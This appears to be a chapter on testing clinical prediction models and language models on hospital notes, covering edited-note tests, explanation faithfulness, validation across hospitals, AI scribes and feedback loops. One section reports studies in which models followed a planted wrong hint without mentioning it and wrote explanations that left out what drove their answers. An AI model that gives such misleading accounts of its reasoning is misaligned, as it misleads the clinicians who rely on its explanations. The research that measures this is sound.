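Logistic regression did so badly with several abnormal signs partly because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as an input increases. If a low temperature raises the predicted risk, a high one must lower it. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, the model predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. A transformer responded to both high and low blood pressure, but not to very slow breathing or high fever. Training on extra, software-generated examples of patients who died didn't solve the problem.

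The 66% comes from artificial patients, so it isn't a rate of missed deaths. Two doctors reviewed 18 of these patients, and the team labelled the rest as deaths if their vital signs stayed in a critical range. A model failed if its prediction was below its alert threshold, which was 0.22 for one of the networks. But a patient with high blood sugar and otherwise healthy values may well have a risk below 22%, so some of the predictions counted as failures could be reasonable estimates.

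The artificial patients were also very different from the training data. Staff rarely leave a dangerous blood pressure untreated for two days, so the models had few similar cases to learn from. Pias and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such conditions can occur in practice. The strongest evidence in their study is that both recurrent networks' predictions barely changed as blood oxygen fell to dangerous levels. That is a defect whatever the right probability would be, so this evidence doesn't depend on the labels.

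### Vital signs in admission notes

*DeVisE* applied the same idea to text by changing one vital sign or demographic characteristic at a time in 1,001 simulated admission notes from MIMIC-IV, which gave 166,731 edited versions. Eight language models then predicted death in the hospital without training on the task. A response counted as correct if the predicted risk rose when the value moved further from normal, or fell when it moved closer.

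| Average of eight models | Complete notes | Short notes with only the tested variables |
|---|---|---|
| Risk moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Yes-or-no prediction changed | 4.4% | 21.9% |

The paper suggests that the other information in a complete note dilutes the effect of a vital sign. Dilution could explain why the changes were smaller. It doesn't directly explain why a third of them went the wrong way, but when the effect is tiny, small irregularities in the model's output can determine the direction.

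Some of the "wrong" responses may also be sensible. The study treats a systolic blood pressure of 90 to 119 as normal and 120 to 139 as high, so a rise from 115 to 125 counts as a deterioration. Few doctors would expect that to raise an intensive care patient's risk of death.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how the models responded to edited notes. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy with complete notes (88%), but its predictions moved in the expected direction in only 64.6% of cases. Phi4-14B had the lowest accuracy (28%), but its predictions did so most often (73.1%). Only 7% of the patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been 93% accurate.

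### A small test set for notes

A team can build a useful behavioural test in a few days. The table lists edits to Mrs Doyle's admission note for testing a model that predicts death in the hospital. Each edit has a control, a change of similar size that should have little effect on the prediction.

| Test | Original | Edited | Expected effect on predicted risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Not confused" | "Confused" | Higher | "Alert and oriented" |
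| Blood pressure | 128/74 | 104/62, then 84/48, then 68/38 | Higher, with the largest rise at the lowest values | 126/74 |
| Removed diagnosis | "History of heart failure" | Phrase deleted | Slightly lower | Delete "arrived with her daughter" |

For a model that predicts diagnoses, the most informative edit is deleting "heart failure" from the note. Mrs Doyle's note still lists her heart medicines and swollen ankles, so the predicted probability of heart failure should fall but stay well above average. If it falls to the average, the model was probably copying the diagnosis from the text. If it hardly changes, the team can delete the medicines too and test whether the model still predicts heart failure from her symptoms.

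The procedure could be:

1. Draw 100 test notes at random from those that contain a suitable phrase for each edit.
2. Check that the edited phrase is within the model's input limit, because changing text that the model never receives has no effect.
3. Ask two clinicians, who haven't seen the predictions, whether each edited note is believable and which way the risk should move. Drop the cases on which they disagree.
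4. Run the original, the edit and the control, and compare the changes in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 and one from 0.30 to 0.46 are then about equal, because both roughly double the odds.
5. Count an edit as passed if the prediction moves in the expected direction by more than 95% of the control edits do.

With 100 notes, a pass rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to find a serious problem with negation, but not to choose between two models with pass rates of 80% and 84%.

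### Are edited notes a fair test?

One objection is that edited notes describe patients who could not exist. *DeVisE* draws its lowest heart rates evenly from 1 to 40 beats per minute, so some notes combine a pulse of 5 with an otherwise ordinary examination. A model might reasonably treat such a value as a typo. Even a believable blood pressure of 68/38 conflicts with a later sentence that calls the patient "stable".

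Researchers can change the later sentence too, but then they can't tell which edit moved the prediction. It is better to test one version with only the number changed and another with both changed. If the predicted risk rises only in the second, the model probably relies more on the doctor's word "stable" than on the number.

An edited note has no correct answer, because nobody knows whether the altered patient would have died. Van Aken and colleagues therefore measured only how predictions changed, not whether they were right. They add that even a real patient's recorded outcome is only one of several possible courses. Their test can show what affects a prediction, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether it should.

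Some exam questions avoid this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a language model has to make the smallest plausible change to a question that would make a different answer correct. One question asks for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, that depends on body weight. Changing the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raises the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, so the new answer is certain.

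In another question, the model changed a 24-year-old man to a woman. An automated judge gave this edit the highest score for plausibility, but the study classed it as invalid, so a plausible edit can still be useless as a test.

Mortality prediction has no formula like the one for the heparin dose. Clinicians can still often agree on whether an edit should raise or lower the predicted risk, which is enough for the small test set above. They can also identify edits that should have no effect, such as replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnoea". These tests can't determine whether a risk of 0.31 should rise to 0.40 or 0.60, which requires data on real patients.

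### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a clinician, and faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction. Suppose a model gives Mrs Doyle a high risk because her note contains a form used mainly for very sick patients, but its explanation mentions her pneumonia and her age. The explanation is plausible and factually true, but it isn't faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations, because a model can give a correct and complete answer that its stated reasoning did not produce.

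Attention weights are the easiest explanation to get from a transformer because the model already computes them. Software can highlight the words that receive the most weight when the model builds its summary of the note. But a weight shows only how much of a token's vector the model mixes in, not how later layers use it. The vector for "pain" may also already contain information from "denies". Mu and Chen cite earlier work in which attention weights were poorly correlated with the model's output.

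Word-importance scores come from running the model on altered copies of the note. LIME, a common method, removes different sets of words, fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses its coefficients as the scores (*Explainability of Large Language Models*, 2025).

SHAP, which Cho and colleagues used to find leaking phrases, works better than deleting one word at a time when two words carry the same information. Suppose a note contains "confused" and "disoriented", and the predicted risk is 0.30 with both words, 0.29 with either one alone and 0.15 with neither. Deleting one word changes the risk by only 0.01, which makes both look unimportant. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word when the other is absent (0.14) and when the other is present (0.01), so each word gets 0.075.

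These scores show which words affected the prediction but not why. A high score for "confused" doesn't show whether the model associates confusion with severe infection or has only learned that the word is common in the notes of patients who died.

Similar-case prototypes explain a prediction by pointing to other patients. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses by comparing parts of a note with those of typical patients. It did better than the baseline models on two public datasets, and doctors found its explanations useful. The prediction is based on the comparison, so the explanation isn't constructed afterwards. However, the network measures similarity between numerical representations of the text, and two notes could be close because they use the same template.

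A language model can explain in ordinary sentences why a patient is at risk. This is the most readable kind of explanation, but the sentences are also model output and don't record the model's internal calculations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* concludes that asking a model to explain itself is not enough to ensure that the explanation is faithful.

### Deleting the evidence that an explanation cites

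Researchers can test any explanation that points to specific text by deleting that text and measuring how much the prediction changes, which is called comprehensiveness. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change more than when they delete random passages of the same length. They can also test sufficiency by keeping only the cited text, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged.

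*SAE-Audit* (2026) applied these tests to 250 clinical trial plans. One method used a small set of readable concepts to predict whether a trial would be completed, and its explanation listed the concepts that contributed most. Deleting the passages this explanation cited moved the prediction in the expected direction for 79% of the plans. For explanations written by two language models, the figure was between 68% and 74% across the two tasks tested, so they were only somewhat less faithful by this measure.

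The most detailed test on patient records comes from Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*. Their system, Cedar, uses a language model to predict outcomes such as high blood pressure in young people with diabetes. It cites the values behind each prediction, mostly structured data, with some social information from notes. The team checked the explanations in several ways:

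- **Do the cited values exist?** Only 4 of 70,246 did not match the record.
- **Are they enough to reproduce the prediction?** Largely, with a mean sufficiency of 0.95.
- **Do they affect it?** Masking the ten most important cited values changed the predicted probability by 0.32 on average, against 0.065 for ten random values.
- **Can doctors follow the explanation?** Two specialists who saw only Cedar's evidence and reasoning reached the same prediction in 92.1% and 88.9% of 63 cases.

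Masking a single citation had little effect, with an average change of 0.08 or less. The citations may still have been relevant, because several laboratory results from the same patient often carry similar information, just as the words "confused" and "disoriented" do above.

The specialists usually agreed with Cedar even when it was wrong. The team had chosen the 63 cases to include many errors, and Cedar was wrong in 31 of them. In 29 of those 31, at least one specialist made the same wrong prediction from the explanation, and in 24 both did. A doctor who reads such an explanation to check a prediction would probably miss most of the errors.

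Further tests showed that Cedar's predictions depended mainly on the recent history of the outcome itself. For type 2 diabetes, a language model given only that history had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for Cedar with the full record. Cedar mostly predicted that a patient's last recorded state would continue. This simple pattern can be hard to see in a long explanation that also discusses weight, medicines and family circumstances.

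### Does written reasoning match what drives the answer?

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 test language models on medical exam questions. The questions are shorter than hospital notes and have agreed answers, so researchers can make many controlled edits.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. In one experiment, the researchers redacted one step of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer.

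The paper's results also suggest that removing steps harmed answers more often than it improved them, since average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The paper concludes the opposite because it compares two rates with different denominators. For GPT-5, the rate of spoiled answers is based on the 92 questions it originally answered correctly, while the rate of repaired answers is based on the eight it got wrong.

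The 10% figure is also weak evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. If a question contains three clues to the same disease, removing one shouldn't change the answer. The same problem affects *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which reports that correct answers to 150 exam questions often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Easy questions may contain several clues that are each enough to answer correctly, so removing any one of them would have little effect.

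The hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing. They added a sentence stating that one option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while about half of Claude's did. A patient's note can contain a similar hint, such as a colleague's suspected diagnosis. A model could repeat that diagnosis but cite laboratory results as the reason, so a doctor would mistake it for an independent opinion.

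Explanations can also omit facts about the patient that affected the model's answer. In one exam question from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest measured effect on a Claude model's answers. The model's explanations often left out both, but always mentioned the physical examination, which had very little effect.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest test, with 14 language models and four sets of exam questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a negation, or replaced a word such as "mild" with "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the written reasoning didn't mention the new word and the answer stayed the same. For example, when they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

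This example shows a clear error, but the 72.9% includes many cases that may not be errors. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model that doesn't mention a patient's new age may have correctly treated it as irrelevant.

A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly, about chance level, and changed its answer after 44% of the edits.

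Other results from the study are harder to dismiss. Corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, as did asking for an answer without any reasoning. So the models could reach their answers to these questions without the written steps. The 72.9% covers 11 models with downloadable weights, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The reasoning of the three commercial models was hidden, so the team could compare only their answers. The results may not apply to the larger reasoning models of late 2026.

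### Explanations that a language model writes for another model

Some systems use one model to make the prediction and a language model to explain it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small feasibility study, *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. A tree-based model predicted death from structured data on 2,353 intensive care stays, with an AUROC of 0.855. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then explained 38 of these predictions, using either a single prompt or four steps that included checking clinical guidelines.

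The team compared the factors in each explanation with the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of shared factors divided by the number of distinct factors across the two lists. If each list has three factors and one is shared, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. Only 14 patients had both SHAP scores and valid explanations.

| Average over 14 patients | Single prompt | Four steps |
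|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SHAP | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Explanation matched the predicted risk level | 92.9% | 78.6% |

The four-step explanations used guidelines much more and scored slightly higher for plausibility, but they overlapped less with the model's most important inputs. With so few patients, the difference in overlap could be due to chance. The study also used automatic scores instead of clinicians' ratings.

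Low overlap is to be expected, because the language model received the patient's data and the predicted probability but no information about how the other model had calculated it. It could only list reasons why such a patient might be at risk, which may help a doctor think about the patient but doesn't explain the prediction. A better design would give the language model the SHAP results and check that it reports them correctly.

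### Training a model to ignore formatting

An explanation method can also help researchers change the model. In August 2026, Mu and Chen presented a way to find formatting patterns inside an encoder and suppress them during fine-tuning. They used the 30-day mortality dataset and worked as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the main experiments, the set had about 8,000 to 11,000 features, and 64 were active for each token.
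2. For each feature, a language model read the ten passages that activated it most strongly, described what they had in common and judged whether it was relevant to mortality. The team ran this step three times.
3. They selected features that all three runs classified as artefacts of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality.
4. During fine-tuning, they subtracted these features from each token's vector and left the rest unchanged.

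If zⱼ is the strength of feature j in a token's vector h, and wⱼ is the direction the autoencoder has learned for it, the new vector is:

h′ = h − Σ zⱼwⱼ, summed over the suppressed features

The artefacts included line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes, the change from a "response" heading to a "plan" heading, and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. A hospital's own notes don't contain these placeholders, so a model that relies on them could fail there.

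The table compares standard fine-tuning with the new method, using one of two autoencoder designs in the main results. The layer is where the researchers removed the features.

| Encoder and layer | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.088 |
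| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.243 | 0.236 | 0.151 | 0.090 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.191 | 0.122 |

Across both designs, AUROC rose significantly in four of the eight comparisons and AUPRC in none. With one design, Clinical-Longformer at layer 11 did worse than before on both metrics. The researchers trained each version once, so their significance tests don't account for variation between training runs.

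The Brier score improved in seven of the eight comparisons, but every version was still worse than giving all patients the average risk of about 3.6%, which would score 0.035.

Deleting visible artefacts from the notes before training gave ClinicalBERT an AUROC of 0.855 at layer 11, almost as high as the new method's 0.858. Deletion worked less well in the other three settings. In a separate test, suppressing artefacts improved the model, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made it worse, which suggests that the choice of features matters.

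The method also estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction and lists the largest contributors. For 30 notes, the researchers compared these estimates with the actual effect of removing each feature, and the rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.976). The list therefore accurately shows which features mattered, but the names the language model gave them are less reliable.

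The paper's main list describes one feature that raised the predicted risk as a worsening of chronic lung disease, but the example passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which looks like a standard instruction on when to call the doctor. Another feature that raised the risk represented a "soft" abdomen, which is a normal finding. A feature that lowered the risk responded to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure", so the model still relied on some formatting after the suppression.

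Mentions of palliative care also raised the predicted risk, so removing formatting doesn't remove signals about the care process. All the notes came from one Boston hospital, so the study can't show whether the method helps elsewhere.

### What passing a test would establish

No single test shows that a model draws sound conclusions from the patient's condition, though each supports a narrower claim.

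| Test passed | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing gender or ethnicity has no effect | The mention itself hardly matters | Whether other words carry the same information |
| Lower blood pressure raises the predicted risk | The model uses the number in the right direction | Whether it gives the number the right weight |
| Reversing a negation changes the prediction correctly | The model handles the tested phrases | Whether it handles other wordings |
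| A disease remains likely after its name is deleted | The model uses other evidence | Whether that evidence is symptoms or treatment |
| Deleting the cited text matters more than deleting random text | The cited text affects the prediction | Whether it does so for the stated reason |
| Cited values match the record | The model didn't invent them | Whether they affected the prediction |
| The explanation mentions a planted hint | It discloses that influence | Whether it discloses others |
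| Clinicians find the explanation convincing | It fits medical knowledge | Whether it is faithful, or the prediction correct |

Failing a test can be more conclusive than passing it. If putting a blood pressure of 68/38 into the notes leaves the prediction unchanged in most of them, and the model did receive the number, then the model has a defect, whatever the explanation.

Explanations are most useful when researchers test them by editing the notes. If an explanation attributes a patient's high risk to her confusion, researchers can change "confused" to "not confused" and see whether the predicted risk falls. They can also add a wrong diagnosis, attributed to a colleague, and check whether the model adopts it without mentioning it in the explanation. Repeating these tests on a few hundred patients would show how often the explanations correctly predict the model's behaviour, which a doctor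 can't judge just by reading them.

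## Testing at other hospitals, in later years and in live use

Hospitals write notes differently from one another, and their writing changes over the years. Behavioural tests don't measure how these differences affect a model, because they change only one detail in a note. External validation tests a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, and temporal validation tests it on patients from a later period. Once doctors see the predictions, researchers need another kind of test, because doctors can respond in ways that change which patients die.

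### Why a model may fail on another hospital's notes

Suppose Mrs Doyle had gone to a different hospital with the same pneumonia. That hospital's template might put a long list of medicines and earlier operations before the present illness in the admission note. An encoder with a 512-token limit might then never receive the fever or the shortness of breath. Abbreviations also differ between hospitals. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, morphine sulphate or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and a model learns the meaning that was common in its training notes.

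In hospitals where doctors copy yesterday's note and add to it, one episode of confusion can appear in six notes, and a word-count model would count it each time. Models trained on MIMIC may also rely on its placeholders for names and dates.

A model trained on notes in one language usually can't be applied directly to notes in another. For example, a word-count model trained on English notes has no weights for Greek words. *Context-Dependent Clinical Narrative Signals of Renal Function Deterioration in Cross-Language Settings* describes separate measures for Greek and English notes, built independently and reviewed by clinicians. Both were associated with measured kidney function.

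Coding habits also differ between hospitals, which changes the labels used to score the model.

The same phrase can also be equally common in two hospitals but mean different things. Yang and colleagues analyse such a case for clinicians' actions. The table applies their reasoning to a written suspicion of sepsis, using invented numbers. The model learned from equal numbers of patients from each hospital, so it predicts the average of the two hospitals' rates.

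| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that mention a suspicion | 50% | 50% |
| Sepsis among patients with a suspicion | 90% | 60% |
| Sepsis among the others | 10% | 40% |
| Model's prediction, with and without a suspicion | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% |
| Correct at a threshold of 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.263 |

In hospital B, the model does worse than predicting 50% for every patient, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. Its probabilities are off by 15 percentage points in both hospitals, but in B they are too extreme because doctors' suspicions are less reliable there. A hospital that monitored only how often the phrase occurs would not notice the problem.

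### Cause of death at two centres

*Enhancing cause of death prediction* (Al-Garadi, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a striking failure of transfer. The study covered 13,708 patients who had died after treatment at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and 34,839 from Mass General Brigham in Boston. The model assigned each death to one of 15 common causes or to "other". It is meant to fill the gap left by state records of causes of death, which can arrive 12 to 18 months late.

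The structured input had 2,048 items, including diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs. The team used Clinical-Longformer to turn each note into 768 numbers, then combined the results for each patient. All data came from the six months before the patient's last encounter. A method based on decision trees made the prediction. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the causes, with more weight on the common ones.

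| Trained at | Input | AUROC at the same centre | AUROC at the other centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Structured data | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Vanderbilt | Structured data and notes | 0.90 | No significant improvement |
| Boston | Structured data | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Boston | Structured data and notes | 0.92 | Not reported |

Adding notes improved predictions when a model was tested at the site where it was trained, especially in Boston. For deaths from Parkinson's disease, notes raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.95 in Boston but left it at 0.89 at Vanderbilt. Even with notes, the Vanderbilt model still performed poorly when tested at another site.

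An AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, which is surprising because about 30% of the patients at each centre died of cancer, and a recorded cancer diagnosis should help predict that cause in any hospital. A drop this large suggests that the centres' data also differed in some technical way, such as units or the handling of missing values. Al-Garadi and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in record systems, coding and patients, but did not test these separately. The death records also came from different sources and partly different years, and COVID-19 caused 7.6% of the deaths at Vanderbilt and 3.3% in Boston.

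The study is also weak evidence about text. The classifier combined notes with structured data, so unreliable structured data could have spoiled the predictions even if the notes transferred well. Testing a notes-only model in both directions would show how well text transfers.

The team tried to improve transfer by keeping only the most useful inputs, but this helped with only some causes of death. They recommend that hospitals share the procedure and train their own models. Recalibration would not be enough, because the ranking itself fails. But local training requires local labels, and cause-of-death labels arrive more than a year late.

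Jiang and colleagues describe effective transfer of Lang1 to another health system. But a study with data from two hospitals doesn't necessarily test transfer. In *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records*, Fernandes, Turley and colleagues (2026) combined patients from Mass General Brigham and MIMIC-III, then split the combined data into training and test sets. This can show whether one model works for both hospitals, but not how well it would work at a third.

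### A delirium model three years later

A random test set from the training years misses changes in performance over time, such as the drop in NYUTron's AUROC on later patients. Temporal validation detects these changes, and testing on each quarter separately would also show whether performance declined slowly or fell suddenly, perhaps because of a new note template.

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York ran a model for predicting delirium, a sudden state of confusion, in live use three years after the model's training data ended. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which covers ward patients aged 60 or over. It calculates a text score from word counts in 12 hours of nurses' and doctors' notes, then combines the score with structured data. The score was the second most important input, after nurses'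 checks of whether patients knew who and where they were and what day it was. Patients who fail that check may already be delirious, so the model probably detects some existing cases as well as predicting new ones.

| | Test patients, 2016–2020 | Live patients, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4,638 | 19,615 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 83% |
| Specificity | 76% | 90% |
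| Alerts that were right | 14% | 19% |

A model's performance seldom improves over time, and the way the study counted cases probably explains much of the rise. The live figures imply that about 530 of the 19,615 admissions (2.7%) had delirium, close to the 519 that staff confirmed with a standard bedside assessment. But staff assessed only 3,031 admissions during those months, so the study appears to have counted the other 16,600 or so as free of delirium.

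Staff used the model's scores to decide whom to assess first. If nobody assessed a delirious patient with a low score, that score counted as a correct prediction. Before the model was in use, staff assessed all eligible patients once and found delirium in 4.6% of admissions. At that rate, the live group would have had about 900 cases. If 2% of the patients without an alert had undetected delirium, the model's sensitivity would be about 50%.

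Assessing a random sample of patients with low scores would show whether the model's performance held up over time. Without such a sample, the live AUROC of 0.94 can't show that it did.

The same system later went live without retraining at a second hospital in the group, Mount Sinai Morningside. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports that it had an AUROC of 0.91 there and that 25.9% of its alerts were correct. This is encouraging for a model that reads notes, but hospitals in one group may share templates and record software. If the team counted unassessed patients in the same way, this AUROC is also too high.

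### Error rates by patient group

A model can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. The example with hospitals A and B also applies to two groups in one hospital. If doctors recognise a disease less reliably in one group, a model that relies on their suspicions will make more errors for that group, even if its input doesn't include group membership.

For each group, researchers should report the share of cases the model misses, the share of other patients it flags in error, and the calibration, all at the threshold the hospital will use. AUROCs for each group aren't enough, because a model can rank patients equally well within two groups and still give one group systematically lower probabilities, so that a shared threshold misses more of that group's cases.

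Neither Al-Garadi and colleagues nor Friedman and colleagues give error rates by patient group in their main results, so the size of any gaps is unclear. In the delirium study, the question matters because the patients whom staff assessed changed considerably:

| Share of assessed admissions | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 44.0% | 32.1% |
| Black patients | 18.9% | 26.0% |
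| Hispanic patients | 20.6% | 27.3% |
| Asian patients | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Surgical patients | 51.2% | 38.9% |

Friedman and colleagues report no such differences between the larger test groups, so how the model selected patients may explain part of the shift. This may be fair, since some groups may have had more delirium. But if the model underestimated the risk for Asian patients, fewer of them would have been assessed, and their missed cases would not appear in the data. Again, the hospital would need to assess some patients with low scores in every group.

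Small groups make these comparisons uncertain. With 50 deaths in a group, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points from another group could easily be due to chance.

Differences in accuracy between patient groups can also emerge after a model goes live. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly in both January and June. Among the 200 patients over 85, the number of correct predictions falls from 180 to 160, while among the other 800 it rises from 720 to 740. Overall accuracy stays at 90%, so it doesn't reveal the decline among the older patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing whether the combination of patient characteristics and correct predictions has changed, which can detect such a shift. The paper also recommends setting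 a minimum group size in advance on clinical grounds. The method requires the true outcomes, so a hospital that predicts 30-day mortality would have to wait at least a month for them.

### Notes drafted by AI

Many doctors now use an "ambient scribe", software that records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note. Other tools summarise earlier notes. Both make the input differ from the older text a prediction model was trained on, much as moving the model to a hospital with different writing habits would.

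Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how such text affects language models that read the record in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. In November 2026 they reported results for 300 MIMIC-III admissions and seven models with downloadable weights. Each model read the notes from the stay and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. They then compared this section with the doctor's version.

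In the first experiment, the team inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes until they made up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate. At 50%, the main model's output was rated 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied human text. This drop was small, about half the normal variation between two runs of the model, but word overlap with the doctors' versions fell for all seven models.

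The harm came from the summaries' content, perhaps because a summary leaves out details and repeats some findings more than others. AI wording alone wasn't the cause, since the score hardly changed when a language model only rephrased copied notes.

The second experiment tested overstated diagnoses. The team added an unconfirmed diagnosis to a passage from a note as a possibility, such as "pulmonary embolism not excluded" in Mrs Doyle's case. The main model mentioned the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the disease often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Summaries that mentioned the diagnosis almost always kept it as a possibility, and the usual quality scores did not detect the problem.

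A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses lacked support in the record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The notes in MIMIC-III predate AI documentation, so the experiment shows the effects such text could have but doesn't measure how often real AI scribes cause them.

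These experiments tested summaries, not predictions of death, diagnoses or readmission. The closest evidence on outcome predictors is a 2022 study, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which repeated text in human-written notes made such models worse. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI authorship changes that effect. An overstated diagnosis could plausibly matter more for a predictor than for a summary, because a word-count model treats "embolism not excluded" much like a confirmed embolism.

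AI scribes may also change how the symptoms recorded in notes relate to what doctors do. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compares 20,302 notes from annual visits at two Boston-area health systems. Notes written with an AI scribe contained more psychiatric symptoms in all six categories than notes from matched visits with a human scribe or no scribe. Yet in visits with an AI scribe, the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe from the same period (odds ratio 0.83, interval 0.72 to 0.95). With human scribes, there was no clear difference (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11).

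A model trained on older notes to predict psychiatric diagnoses would probably predict higher risks for these patients, although fewer of them received a diagnosis or treatment. The study can't show which notes were more accurate. A language model estimated the symptoms from the text, and a scribe that records everything a patient mentions will write notes with more symptoms even if the patients are no sicker. Doctors also weren't assigned to scribes at random.

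Most doctors edit the AI drafts, which puts some of their own judgment back into the text. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 note sections from outpatient clinics with their AI drafts. In the passages that doctors reworded, expressions of uncertainty rose from 6,990 to 10,381. The paper presents this as a shift towards caution, but the new passages were also 43% longer, so the rate per word rose by only about 3%. Better evidence of such a shift is that 3,440 sections became less certain, while 2,516 became more certain. The most common substitution was "possibly" in place of "likely".

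A companion study, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, looked for words that can express a negative view of the patient. They occurred in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed sections, though the word list is broad and includes "control", which often refers to blood pressure or diabetes. Doctors added "apparently" 853 times and "refused" 109 times, and such words can reveal what they think of a patient's account. A model that relies on these words could do worse in a clinic where doctors sign drafts without changing them.

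Hospitals should therefore record which notes began as AI drafts and report a model's performance on them separately. Researchers could also run the model on both the draft and the signed version of the same note. A large difference between the two predictions would show that the model's output depends heavily on the doctor's edits.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into 200 with a 40% predicted risk of death and 800 with a 5% risk. On past patients it is perfectly calibrated, so 80 of the high-risk group and 40 of the low-risk group die. The hospital then gives doctors the predictions. The table shows two possible results, assuming that care changes only for the high-risk group.

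| | Past patients | Early treatment works | Doctors limit treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 200 high-risk patients | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Deaths among 800 low-risk patients | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| High-risk patients who die | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

In the second column, the model helps save 40 lives, so half of the deaths it predicted in the high-risk group don't happen and its AUROC falls. In the third column, 40 more people die and the AUROC rises, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep this harmful system and withdraw the useful one.

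Retraining can make matters worse. Once treatment has succeeded, a retrained model would predict a 20% risk for the same high-risk patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, and deaths may rise again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a low predicted chance of survival keeps patients from being treated. A hospital reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts 9% for stem-cell transplant patients. None of them receive the treatment, more of them die, and the next version of the model predicts a 0% chance. The hospital would not find out if better technology had made the treatment worthwhile for them.

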